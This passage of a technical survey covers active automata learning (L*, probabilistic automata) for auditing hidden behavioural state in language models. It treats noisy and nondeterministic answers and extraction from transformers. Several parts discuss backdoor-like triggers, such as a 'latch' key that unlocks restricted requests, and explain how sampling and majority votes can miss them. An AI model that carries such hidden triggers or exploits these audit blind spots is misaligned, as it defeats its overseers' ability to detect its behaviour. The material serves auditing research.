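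"Smallest" also means something different here. Mayr and colleagues describe two PDFAs that give the same probability to every finite string. Both write the pair ab over and over. One always assigns probability 0.1 to a and 0.2 to b. The other does the same for the first pair, then swaps the two probabilities for all later pairs. The product is 0.02 in either order, so a string of m pairs has probability 0.02^m × 0.3 in both machines, and all other strings have probability zero. The second machine has more states than the first, so it doesn't have the fewest states possible for these string probabilities. Mayr and colleagues still call it weakly minimal, because its states all have different next-symbol distributions. A learner that compares those distributions would keep every state.

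The example depends on most of the probability going to strings that never end. Finite strings account for only about 0.6% of the total in these machines. If a model always ends its strings eventually, the string probabilities determine the next-symbol probabilities after every prefix the model could write, so the two machines could not both exist. Token probabilities give an auditor more information than whole-string probabilities when the model may run on forever, or when the auditor queries prefixes the model would never write.

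Another option is to give up determinism. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) learns automata in which a new prefix needs no state of its own if its row is a weighted sum of existing rows. The extracted automata approximated their networks accurately and ran about 1,300 times faster. But after reading a prefix, such an automaton is in a weighted mixture of states, so it doesn't sort histories into groups. The method also needs a threshold, because a network's noisy outputs never make a row exactly a weighted sum of others. If the threshold is too large, the learner tends to ignore counterexamples.

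### How the learners compare in practice

In 2022, Mayr and colleagues compared QuaNT with a learner they had modelled on Weiss and colleagues' learner. The targets were random PDFAs with roughly 100 to 300 states and two symbols. QuaNT used 1,000 bins, and the other learner used a tolerance of 0.001. Both made perfect predictions, but QuaNT was up to about 60 times faster. It was slower only when a target had just two distributions across all its states, so that a single query rarely identified a state. QuaNT also learned targets with around 5,000 states, which Mayr and colleagues estimated would have taken the other learner almost a month.

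These results give little evidence about which definition of a state is better. The speed came partly from using a tree instead of a table, which is unrelated to the use of bins. The targets were also true finite automata, and the program could compare them exactly with each hypothesis. In most of the tests, nearly every state had its own distribution, so the hard cases, in which a network's probabilities drift or cluster near a boundary, rarely came up.

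Weiss and colleagues tested their learner on LSTM neural networks trained as language models. Seven of the networks had learned probabilistic versions of the Tomita languages. Three more had learned small PDFAs, with nine, five and four states, in which the current state depends on the whole history, for instance on whether the number of 0s so far is odd or even. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner recovered the right states and moves for all ten. On the last three, the learned automaton's most likely next symbol always matched the network's. An n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few, differed from the network on 12% to 19% of predictions.

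The other ten networks came from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition whose data include natural language, software and biology. On one of them, the learner with a tolerance of 0.1 quickly accepted a single-state automaton, whose predictions differed from the network's 38% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no probability thresholds, it found 152 states, and the predictions differed 9% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner finishes too quickly. This is sensible for making a good approximation, but the number of states then depends partly on when the user decides the approximation is good enough.

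On seven of the SPiCe networks, the learner reached its limit of 5,000 stored prefixes and returned automata with between 4,987 and 5,000 states. Except when it processes a counterexample, the learner stores a new prefix only if some suffix separates it from every stored prefix by more than 0.1. These networks therefore distinguish thousands of histories even at a fairly coarse tolerance. Despite their size, six of the seven automata agreed with their network less often than an n-gram model built from five million samples did. The gap was largest for an automaton with 4,999 states, which disagreed with its network on 44% of predictions, compared with 8% for the n-gram model.

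## What happens when answers are sampled or noisy?

Many interfaces return only sampled replies, which can differ each time the auditor sends the same string. L* can't handle this variation because it assigns two rows to different states whenever they differ at all.

### One wrong answer on the latch

If the latch wrongly rejects krrr just once, L* adds krr as a fourth state, because the suffix r now falsely distinguishes krr from kr.

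The mistake then makes some moves wrong too. To find where r leads from the new state, L* looks up the row for krrr. Its first entry is the same wrong reject, and its second entry, for krrrr, is a correct accept, so the row matches that of Open. In the new hypothesis, r therefore leads from Granted to the false state, from there to Open, and from Open to Granted. The real latch grants every request after a key, but this automaton refuses every third request in an unbroken run.

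A test with six requests after the key would expose the error. But L* stores its answers to avoid repeating queries, so the wrong reject stays in the table. The learner now needs an automaton that behaves like the latch on every string except krrr. The smallest one has seven states, four more than the latch, because it has to recognise when the whole string so far is ε, k, kr or krr.

### How many samples does a cell need?

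The obvious remedy is to send each string many times and record how often the system accepts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency in m independent samples differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Suppose a cell's true probability has one of two known values that are γ apart. The auditor can tell which one it is if the estimate is within γ/2. Setting t = γ/2 and allowing an error probability of δ′ for the cell gives

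m = (2/γ²) · ln(2/δ′).

For a table of 1,000 cells and a 1% chance of any error, δ′ is 0.00001. With a gap of γ = 0.1, the auditor needs about 2,400 samples per cell, or 2.4 million in all. The size of the gap matters much more than the size of the table. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the total to 244 million, while keeping γ at 0.1 and using ten times as many cells raises it to only about 29 million, or 2,900 per cell. If a chatbot grants a request nine times in ten after one history and one time in ten after another, the gap is 0.8 and 39 samples per cell are enough.

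An auditor usually doesn't know the two values in advance and has to compare one cell's frequency with another's. To distinguish a gap of γ from no gap, the auditor then needs each estimate to be within γ/4 of its true value, which takes four times as many samples, or about 9,800 per cell when γ = 0.1. If the interface returns token probabilities, a single query per cell replaces these samples.

### Noise that repeats

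This arithmetic assumes that every repeat is an independent draw. Repeating a query averages out independent noise but not persistent noise, where the system gives the same wrong answer each time.

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, count an error as persistent if the system's most common answer to a query is wrong. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether binary numbers were divisible by three, with 30 samples for each number. For several numbers, more than half the answers were wrong, so taking more samples and going with the majority would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

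An auditor can also accidentally turn fresh noise into persistent noise by storing the first answer, as with krrr, or by fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. Each string then always gets the same reply, which looks like the repeatable system L* requires, but a different seed could produce a different automaton.

### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next token. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, identical prompts can produce different replies. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and received 80 different replies. They first diverged at around the 103rd token.

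The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change that order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this batch effect as a primary reason most language model services seem nondeterministic to users. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

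In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using different batch sizes and several kinds of hardware. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less, and the pattern was similar for all four models. An auditor choosing among distinguishing suffixes should therefore prefer one that leads to token probabilities near 0 or 1. Probabilities in the middle of the range may also cross a bin boundary between runs.

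Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated benchmark questions word for word at temperature zero. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, one run was right and the other wrong. At those rates, two runs of a 1,000-cell table would disagree in about 2 to 49 cells, and a single wrong cell was enough to corrupt the latch.

Answers can vary more when replies are longer or the hardware differs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model of 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 9% in accuracy on a mathematics test across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Those runs used a common 16-bit number format, and with 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared. So two auditors with different machines might each get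 perfectly repeatable answers that differ from the other's.

Providers can remove the effect of batching by always doing the sums in the same order. With that change, all 1,000 replies from Qwen3-235B were identical. The change makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version. An outside auditor can't switch this on but could ask the provider to do so during an audit.

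### How much noise can L* take?

Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, added noise to several hundred random DFAs, most with between 10 and 50 states. They ran Kearns and Vazirani's version of L\* on each noisy system and checked whether the learned DFA was closer to the original than the noisy system was. Random strings, 99 symbols long on average, replaced the teacher, and the learner stopped after at most 250 rounds. All the noise was persistent, meaning that the system always gave the same answer to the same string.

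In the first experiment, the noise flipped each string's answer with a small probability. The averages are over 50 DFAs.

| Answers flipped | Strings on which the learned automaton differs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

When the noise flipped 0.15% of answers or fewer, L* removed most of the errors. At 0.25% and above, it added more than it removed, and with 1% noise the automaton was wrong over twelve times as often as the system it came from. This may be because one false state can misdirect infinitely many other strings, as happened with the latch. Changing random symbols in the input instead of flipping the output gave a similar threshold.

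For comparison, if two runs at temperature zero disagree in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, each answer is off in roughly 0.1% to 2.5%. Most of that range is above the threshold. But this noise is largely fresh, meaning it varies each time the same query is asked, so repeating queries can reduce it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left fresh noise for future work.

The experiments measured accuracy on random strings, not whether the learned automaton had the right number of states. Each round of the algorithm adds a state, so a run that used all 250 rounds would end with about 250 states, even if the original automaton had 30. The learned automaton could predict very well and still be useless for counting the original's states.

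In the last experiment, the noise followed a rule. Each symbol had a numerical value, and the noisy system also accepted any string whose values summed to zero or less. No finite automaton can track such a sum exactly. At every noise level, even when the noisy system differed from the original on only 0.025% of strings, the learned automaton was on average further from the original than the noisy system was. It was closer to the noisy system than to the original, so L* was learning the extra rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conjecture that L* filters out noise only when the noise has no structure to learn. In support, they prove that randomly flipping a language's answers almost surely produces a language that no computer program can list.

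### Systems that are random by design

So far the target has been a deterministic machine whose answers are noisy. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) treat the randomness as part of the system. In a Markov decision process, the user chooses an input and the system responds at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state. One of their examples is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a press of the button, gives coffee with probability 0.8 and resets with probability 0.2. They study processes in which the input and output together determine the next state.

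The Myhill–Nerode definition still applies, except that a history now includes the system's outputs as well as the user's inputs. Two histories are equivalent if they end in the same output and every continuation gives the same output probabilities after both. Some histories are therefore slow to test, because the learner has to wait until the system happens to produce them. If a chatbot's interface accepts a whole past conversation, an auditor can avoid the wait by writing in the model's earlier replies.

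The learner compares output frequencies in two cells. With n₁ and n₂ samples, it declares them different if the frequencies of some output are further apart than

(√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/α)),

where α controls the risk of a false alarm. With 100 samples in each cell and α = 0.05, a gap must exceed 0.27 to count. This is a tolerance, so it isn't transitive, and the learner has to group rows around the ones with the most data. Unlike a tolerance that the auditor fixes in advance, however, it shrinks as the samples accumulate. Moves with too little data lead to a special state called "chaos", so the automaton shows where the learner doesn't yet know the answer.

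Tappler and colleagues prove that the learner finds the correct minimal model as the number of samples goes to infinity. They don't say how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), a recent research agenda for the field still lists PAC guarantees for such systems as an open challenge.

They then compared the learner with IoAlergia, a method that merges states using a fixed sample of random runs. Both methods received about the same total amount of output.

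| System | True states | Runs sampled by the L* learner | States found by the L* learner | States found by IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small map | 35 | 391,530 | 35 | 21 |
| Robot on a larger map | 72 | 515,950 | 72 | 31 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 1,567,487 | 109 | 86 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 98,064 | 163 | 94 |

Choosing the inputs clearly helps, but thousands of runs per state is a lot for systems this small. For the slot machine, learning with a stricter stopping rule took 7.5 million runs and gave better probabilities with the same 109 states.

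The consensus protocol is the most worrying case for an auditor. Two processes are supposed to agree on heads or tails, but in the worst case they finish in one particular kind of disagreement with probability 0.107. In the learned model this probability was zero, because the states involved are hard to reach and the learner had not sampled them enough.

### A language model as an unreliable teacher

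Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez instead use a language model to help a learner recover the DFA for a regular language that someone has described in words. The model answers membership queries about the language, and a separate, perfect teacher answers equivalence queries. Their algorithm, CAPAL, is designed to tolerate persistent errors in the model's answers.

CAPAL compares two prefixes on a whole set of suffixes and counts the disagreements, rather than relying on a single cell. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two prefixes that lead to the same state still get different answers with probability 2η(1 − η), because the answers differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. For η = 0.1 this is 18%. CAPAL separates the prefixes only if their disagreement rate exceeds this by a margin that allows for chance. It also uses the teacher's counterexamples to correct wrong labels.

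The tests used GPT-4o as the unreliable teacher and 200 DFAs with 2 to 50 states. LearnAnyway is an older algorithm by Angluin and others that uses counterexamples to correct suspected mistakes.

| How GPT-4o answered | Error rate | Learned exactly by L* | By LearnAnyway | By CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| With written reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| With reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
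| With reasoning and contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program that answers | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

Better answers helped at least as much as the better algorithm did. L* with the program did better than CAPAL with written reasoning alone. In an audit, however, an automaton learned with the program would describe the program and not the model's own behaviour.

The same-state test can miss hidden state that affects only a few suffixes. On the latch, Open and Granted differ only on the empty suffix. With 20 suffixes, they truly disagree on 5%, well below the 18% that CAPAL would attribute to noise, so the test treats them as the same state until the teacher returns a counterexample. A backdoor also affects very few suffixes. Chen and colleagues found that CAPAL still usually succeeded when the teacher missed up to 10% of wrong hypotheses, and that asking the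 teacher four times brought accuracy close to 100%. But each miss in their simulation was independent, whereas an auditor who always draws test strings in the same way may miss the same trigger each time.

### When the error is the finding

An "error" in these experiments is a departure from a DFA that the researchers already had. An auditor has no such DFA, since the target is whatever the model does. If a deployed latch refuses krrr every time, it has seven behavioural states, and the seven-state automaton is correct. An algorithm that simplified it back to three states would remove the behaviour that the auditor most needs to report. Learning the extra rule that spoiled the results for Khmelnitsky and colleagues would likewise be a success in an audit, because L* picked up a systematic departure from the expected behaviour.

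Majority votes can hide a finding even when the noise is independent for each query. If a chatbot grants a restricted request 3% of the time, a majority vote over 2,400 samples will record a refusal and discard about 72 grants. It is safer to record how often each answer occurs and filter out only what goes away when the auditor repeats the query.

Repeating a query can't show what causes a persistent oddity, though. An auditor has to choose actual words for n, the latch's ordinary message, and if the auditor always uses the same sentence, a quirk of that sentence will look like a state. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its meaning altered whether the answer was correct in up to 16.4% of cases, far more than repeating the question did. If the quirk disappears when the auditor rewords the message, it is still part of the model's behaviour, but it depends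 on the wording and not on whether a key came earlier.

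## What has been extracted from transformer language models?

For a given prompt and rule for picking tokens, the set of replies a model can write is fixed, even though sampled replies vary between runs. Whether a string belongs to that set is a yes-or-no question, so an auditor can answer L*'s membership queries without averaging over samples or setting a tolerance for probabilities. Bhattamishra and colleagues have developed this approach furthest, on small transformers they trained themselves and on pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

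### The strings a model can write

Chat software usually drops unlikely tokens before it picks the next one. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p decoding keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p decoding keeps every token that is at least p times as probable as the most probable one. A model's truncated support is the set of strings it can still write under such a rule, meaning those in which the rule keeps every token at its position, including the end marker after the last one.

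Checking this requires the next-token probabilities after every prefix, not just sampled text. It also requires a decoding rule with a cutoff, because a transformer normally gives every token some probability above zero. Without a cutoff, its support contains every string and the minimal automaton has one state.

Even with a cutoff, the support can miss what an auditor is looking for. In the probabilistic latch, the probability of r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 once a k has switched the latch from Locked to Open. Min-p decoding at 0.05 keeps every symbol in both states, so the support again contains every string. At 0.25, it keeps r only in Open, but it also drops k in Locked, so no string in the support contains a k and the learner never reaches Open. To see what k does, an auditor has to put it in the prompt, where the decoding rule doesn't apply.

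### Turning a wrong label into a counterexample

Almost every string a model generates is in its support, so samples from it contain few rejected strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues compensate by labelling every prefix of each sampled string. One label records whether the string could have ended there, and one label for each symbol in the alphabet records whether that symbol could have come next. A string of N symbols over an alphabet of s symbols therefore has (s + 1)(N + 1) labels.

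These labels carry information about strings that the model can't generate. If the model generates only 1s, its strings alone would never rule out an automaton that accepts every string of 0s and 1s, but the labels show that 0 can't come next. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if a minimal DFA differs from the minimal target DFA, and the target accepts at least one string, then the two give different labels to some string that the target accepts.

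Their learner samples labelled strings from the model and compares the labels with those of its hypothesis automaton. L* can't use a wrong label directly, so the learner turns it into an ordinary counterexample.

| Where the labels differ | How the learner gets a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Whether the string may end here | It uses the prefix itself |
| The hypothesis allows a next symbol that the model doesn't | It adds the symbol and a suffix that the hypothesis accepts, and the model rejects the result |
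| The model allows a next symbol that the hypothesis doesn't | It adds the symbol and asks the model to finish the string, and the hypothesis rejects the result |

The request in the last row is a generation query. Membership queries can't efficiently replace it, because guessing an accepted ending can take exponentially many tries, as with a combination lock.

One example is the language that repeats 10 zero or more times. With only the empty suffix, L* finds two states, one for the empty string and one for everything else, so its first hypothesis accepts only the empty string. The model's labels show that a string in the language can start with 1. The learner prompts the model to continue from 1, and the model outputs 0. The resulting string, 10, is an ordinary counterexample, and it yields the suffix 0, which separates the prefix 1 from the prefix 0. The hypothesis then has the correct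 three states.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a DFA with at most n states accepts exactly the strings that the model can generate. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner returns a DFA that gets every label right on all but a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest string the model generates.

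The proof relies on the learner never having more than n states, as with L*, and stopping only when its automaton matches every label in the sample. There are at most 2ⁿ · n^(sn+1) DFAs of that size, and one with an error rate above ε matches the labels of m random strings with probability at most e^(−εm). A large enough sample therefore rules out every such DFA with probability at least 1 − δ. For 86 states, eight symbols and ε = δ = 0.01, this argument requires about 313,000 strings. The experiments succeeded with far fewer, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

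The theorem also assumes that the support is regular, which nobody has shown for a large language model. If it isn't, the learner may keep finding new states forever, and a generation query may never end, although Bhattamishra and colleagues did not see this happen. The guarantee covers only strings that the model is likely to generate.

### Small transformers trained on known languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings from 11 regular languages, whose minimal DFAs have from 2 to 86 states. Six were Tomita languages, and one was parity, the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. The other four were languages of balanced brackets nested up to a fixed depth. A DFA for one of these needs one state for each possible sequence of open brackets, plus one for strings that no continuation can put in the language. With four kinds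 of bracket and a maximum depth of three, that is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 1 = 86 states.

They used min-p decoding at 0.05 and ran the learner ten times for each sample size. The table gives the average number of states it found.

| Language | States in the target | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 2 kinds, depth 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Brackets, 2 kinds, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
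| Brackets, 3 kinds, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Brackets, 4 kinds, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

The new learner recovered the bracket languages with about 100 examples. Plain L*, which learned only whether each example was accepted or rejected, failed on the three bracket languages used to compare the two methods, even with 1,000 examples. About 99.5% of those examples were in the support, so L* had very little to learn from. The new learner made more than four fifths of its corrections on these languages with generation queries.

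For parity, all 1,000 strings that the transformer generated had an odd number of 1s, so an auditor who checked only its output would have found no errors. But a few of the transformer's labels differed from those of the correct two-state automaton, and in one run these differences led the learner to build an automaton with 26 states in under ten seconds. Bhattamishra and colleagues then compared the two automata and, in 16 seconds, listed 1,000 strings on which they disagreed. The transformer was wrong about 987 of them. For example, it couldn't generate 001 followed by ten 0s, although that string has a single 1.

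As with L*, the count is a lower bound, so the transformer's support needs at least 26 states. Whether a run found them depended on the sample. With 100 examples, every run returned the two-state automaton, and the reported averages imply that three of the ten runs still did with 1,000.

Imperfectly trained transformers gave similar results on other languages. One trained on the 8-state bracket language had a support with at least 189 states, although all 1,000 strings it generated were correct. Longer training removed such errors in every language except parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that the automaton of a poorly trained transformer typically has thousands of states. The learner slowed down after finding about 1,000 of them and sometimes hadn't finished after a day.

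### Transformers that accept or reject

Other researchers have extracted automata from transformers trained as classifiers. Weiss and colleagues' method of searching for counterexamples relies on a recurrent network's hidden vector, which a transformer doesn't have. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's classifications and the final vector it computes for each string. They then extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

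They tried this on 16 regular languages with BERT, a transformer design for classifying text. The automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string for eight languages and on 95% to 99.6% of strings for four more. Agreement was 69% to 76% for the remaining four, which the transformer had failed to learn. Its own accuracy on those languages was close to chance.

The weakness of this approach is that L* finds distinctions made by the recurrent network, which only imitates the transformer. A suffix that separates two prefixes for the recurrent network may not separate them for the transformer, and an auditor would have to run the transformer on both strings to find out. Zhang and colleagues extracted automata with around 30 states for languages the transformer had learned badly, and they interpret the size as a sign of memorisation, but some of those states may come from the recurrent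 network. High agreement between the extracted automaton and the transformer doesn't show that they make the same distinctions either. On parity, the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, even though the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed with the transformer on only 50%.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the imitator is unnecessary. They query the transformer directly and search for counterexamples in the activations just before its output layer. They trained very small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For six languages that such transformers can learn, 17 of the 18 extractions returned exactly the target machine.

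Parity was again difficult, and the transformers were right only for strings shorter than those in training. Two of the three extractions nevertheless stopped within a quarter of a second, because the search had no conflicts left to examine. The extracted machines were still far from accurate, on average matching the transformers' predictions near the end of long strings only half the time.

### Grammars for nested strings

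No DFA recognizes balanced brackets of unlimited depth. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract visibly pushdown grammars instead. In these grammars, each symbol opens a level of nesting, closes one or does neither, so the symbols alone determine the nesting depth at any point. The learner represents strings as trees and uses an extension of L* to trees. An earlier version searched for counterexamples inside a recurrent network, but da Silva and Yovine search with random trees and need only accept or reject answers.

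The earlier version of the learner also recorded a reject for any string with unmatched brackets without querying the network, because no grammar of this kind could accept such a string. Da Silva and Yovine compared this learner with one that does query the network about such strings, using a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets.

| Learner | States | Grammar rules | Unmatched strings sent to the transformer | Of these, accepted |
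|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes unmatched strings are rejected | 2 | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| Asks the transformer | 53 | 259 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

(In the first row, a separate monitor sent the 78 strings, and the learner did not see the answers.) The first learner returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, but the transformer accepted thousands of strings with too many opening or closing brackets. Any one of the 9,535 strings shows that the transformer doesn't follow the grammar, though they don't give an error rate because they aren't a random sample. An auditor who fills in "obvious" answers to save queries can hide the behaviour that the audit should find.

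Moving from automata to grammars also has a theoretical drawback. Da Silva and Yovine note that visibly pushdown languages do not, in general, have a unique minimal automaton. Two auditors could therefore correctly describe the same system but report different sets of states.

### The vocabulary problem

All these networks use alphabets of a few symbols. The learner's table grows in proportion to the size of the alphabet. With 1,000 states and 1,000 suffixes, the table has about two million entries for two symbols, but 150 billion for the roughly 150,000 tokens of the Qwen3 models.

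Researchers have therefore reduced the alphabet, either by restricting the model's output to a few chosen symbols or by defining a small alphabet and translating each symbol into tokens. In both cases the automaton describes the model together with the restriction. For instance, a model that would have answered with a sentence has to answer with a digit.

In their study of GPT-2, Carrasco and colleagues translated symbols into tokens. A separate automaton, the guide, determines which symbols may come next, and GPT-2 supplies the probabilities. If a symbol corresponds to several tokens, their program multiplies the tokens' probabilities. In one test, the symbols included ten fields of work, such as medicine and art, and the program kept the two most probable ways to complete a sentence. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has a setting that adds a space before a word. "Medicine" is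 a single token with the space but three tokens, "med", "ic" and "ine", without it.

| Beginning of the sentence | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

An auditor testing the same model for gender bias would get quite different results depending on a setting that few reports would mention. Bhattamishra and colleagues also warn that an automaton over tokens isn't in general an automaton over text, because the same text can often be cut into tokens in several ways, and a model may treat them differently.

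Carrasco and colleagues also used GPT-2 to generate numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. They drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the extracted PDFA, and statistical tests found no significant difference. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits, the PDFA still matched the distribution of first digits, but finer tests showed clear differences. The learner had 300 seconds for this task instead of 30.

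### Pretrained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters

Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided tokenizers by using two versions of Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, which reads and writes bytes. A prompt contained a description of a language in words, a few examples and a request for another string. The model could write only two symbols and a newline, which marked the end. The learner received 100 strings sampled with top-p at 0.9. Accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 new strings on which the automaton got every label right.

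| Language in the prompt | States needed | States, 1B model | Accuracy | States, 7B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated | 3 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| No 000 anywhere | 4 | 7 | 99.5% | 35 | 99.6% |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 99.8% | 128 | 96.4% |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 99.2% | 39 | 98.1% |
| One kind of bracket, depth 4 | 6 | 53 | 94.0% | 99 | 97.8% |

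These are probably the best results so far for pretrained language models. The automata predict what the models can write much better than the intended languages do. For strings without 000, the correct four-state automaton got every label right on none of the test strings, for either model. (One wrong label near the start of every string is enough to cause this.)

The larger model usually had the larger automaton, although it followed the instructions better. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two models' automata to find strings that only one model could write. The 1B model could write invalid strings, such as ones that left brackets open or sometimes nested them too deeply. The 7B model's errors tended to be valid strings that it couldn't write, such as 00000 in the third language.

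The method failed when the language had two kinds of bracket. Fewer than 30% of the strings that the 7B model wrote were correct, and the learner found more than 1,000 states without matching its sample. The results also depended on the decoding rule. For the first language, the 1B model's automaton differed from the correct one on two strings when top-p was 0.9 and on more than 500 when it was 0.95.

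### Numbers from Qwen3

Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, applied L* to four Qwen3 models, two with 4 billion parameters and two with 30 billion. The prompt asked for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The 13-symbol alphabet consisted of the ten digits, the point, the minus sign and the letter e. A nine-state DFA defined which strings were valid numbers.

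In one set of runs, Iturbide and colleagues applied no cutoff, so the models could in principle write any valid number. These runs are a good test of the method because the correct answer is known to be the nine-state DFA. For all four models, L* proposed an automaton with seven or eight states that passed a PAC test with ε = δ = 0.001. All four automata were wrong because they accepted strings that aren't numbers. With ε = δ = 0.0001, L* found the correct automaton for one of the smaller models, in 419 seconds instead of 40. The researchers did not repeat this for the other models because of the computation required.

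The recommended settings for Qwen3 caused a worse failure. They include a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For the newer 30-billion-parameter model, L* returned an automaton that rejects everything, and the test accepted it every time. The model did write numbers, but it could produce fewer than 100 different outputs, and none of them appeared among the test strings, half of which were random and half valid numbers. The sampling test therefore missed the model's normal behaviour, even though no secret key hid it.

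Iturbide and colleagues then asked which strings a model could begin to write, whether or not it could finish them. This time, the automata extracted from three of the four models had four states, and these also passed the test. One of these three models wrote only 1.23e-1 in 3,000 samples. If that is the only number it can write, the correct automaton has nine states, one for each of the string's eight prefixes (counting the empty one) and one for all other strings.

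### How far this is from a deployed system

The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models are the largest in any of these studies. They use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token and are much less capable than the systems that companies now deploy. The main obstacle to extracting automata from deployed systems is their larger vocabularies and longer replies, rather than model size, since a membership query takes only one pass through the model. Even with 13 symbols and at most nine states, runs on the Qwen3 models took minutes and often ended with a wrong automaton. A deployed chatbot chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and its replies run to hundreds of tokens.

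The experiments also kept the prompt fixed and recovered what a model keeps track of in its own output, such as how many brackets are open. An auditor of chatbots usually has a different kind of state in mind, like that of the latch, whose key arrives in a user's message and takes effect in a later turn. Since a prompt is a prefix, an auditor could learn one automaton after a conversation with the key and another after a conversation without it, then search for a string on which they differ, as Bhattamishra and colleagues did for two models. None of these studies tried this with conversations.

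## What if the model has no small set of states?

L* stops only if its target has finitely many behavioural states. Every language model that runs on a computer meets this condition, but it can have too many states for any algorithm to list in practice. An auditor then needs another way to describe the information the model retains from earlier input.

### Finite, but far too large to list

A recurrent network with fixed precision has finitely many internal states, and at most that many behavioural states. A transformer that reads only the last L tokens is finite-state too, because its answer depends only on those tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and L = 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of that length.

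A fixed window can also give a simple rule a large automaton. Suppose a transformer has learned the latch, but its window holds only the last L symbols. A key drops out of the window once L symbols have followed it, so the model's future answers depend on how long ago the last k appeared. Its minimal automaton has 2L − 1 states instead of three, or 1,999 for a window of 1,000 symbols. These states are all distinct, since a run of n's of the right length followed by r separates a more recent key from an older one.

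Theorists often study idealised networks with unlimited precision or an unlimited window. Such a network can count without limit, so it can recognise balanced brackets at any depth. The language of balanced brackets has infinitely many behavioural states, one for each number of open brackets, plus one for strings that no continuation can balance. A real network can follow the same rule only up to some depth.

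Suppose L* tries to learn balanced brackets of one kind, and the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample.

| States in the hypothesis | What it gets right | Next counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrongly accepts some unbalanced strings | )) |
| 3 | Nesting up to depth 1 | (()) |
| 4 | Nesting up to depth 2 | ((())) |
| 5 | Nesting up to depth 3 | (((()))) |

The hypotheses keep growing by one state at a time, so the number of states shows only how deep the search went.

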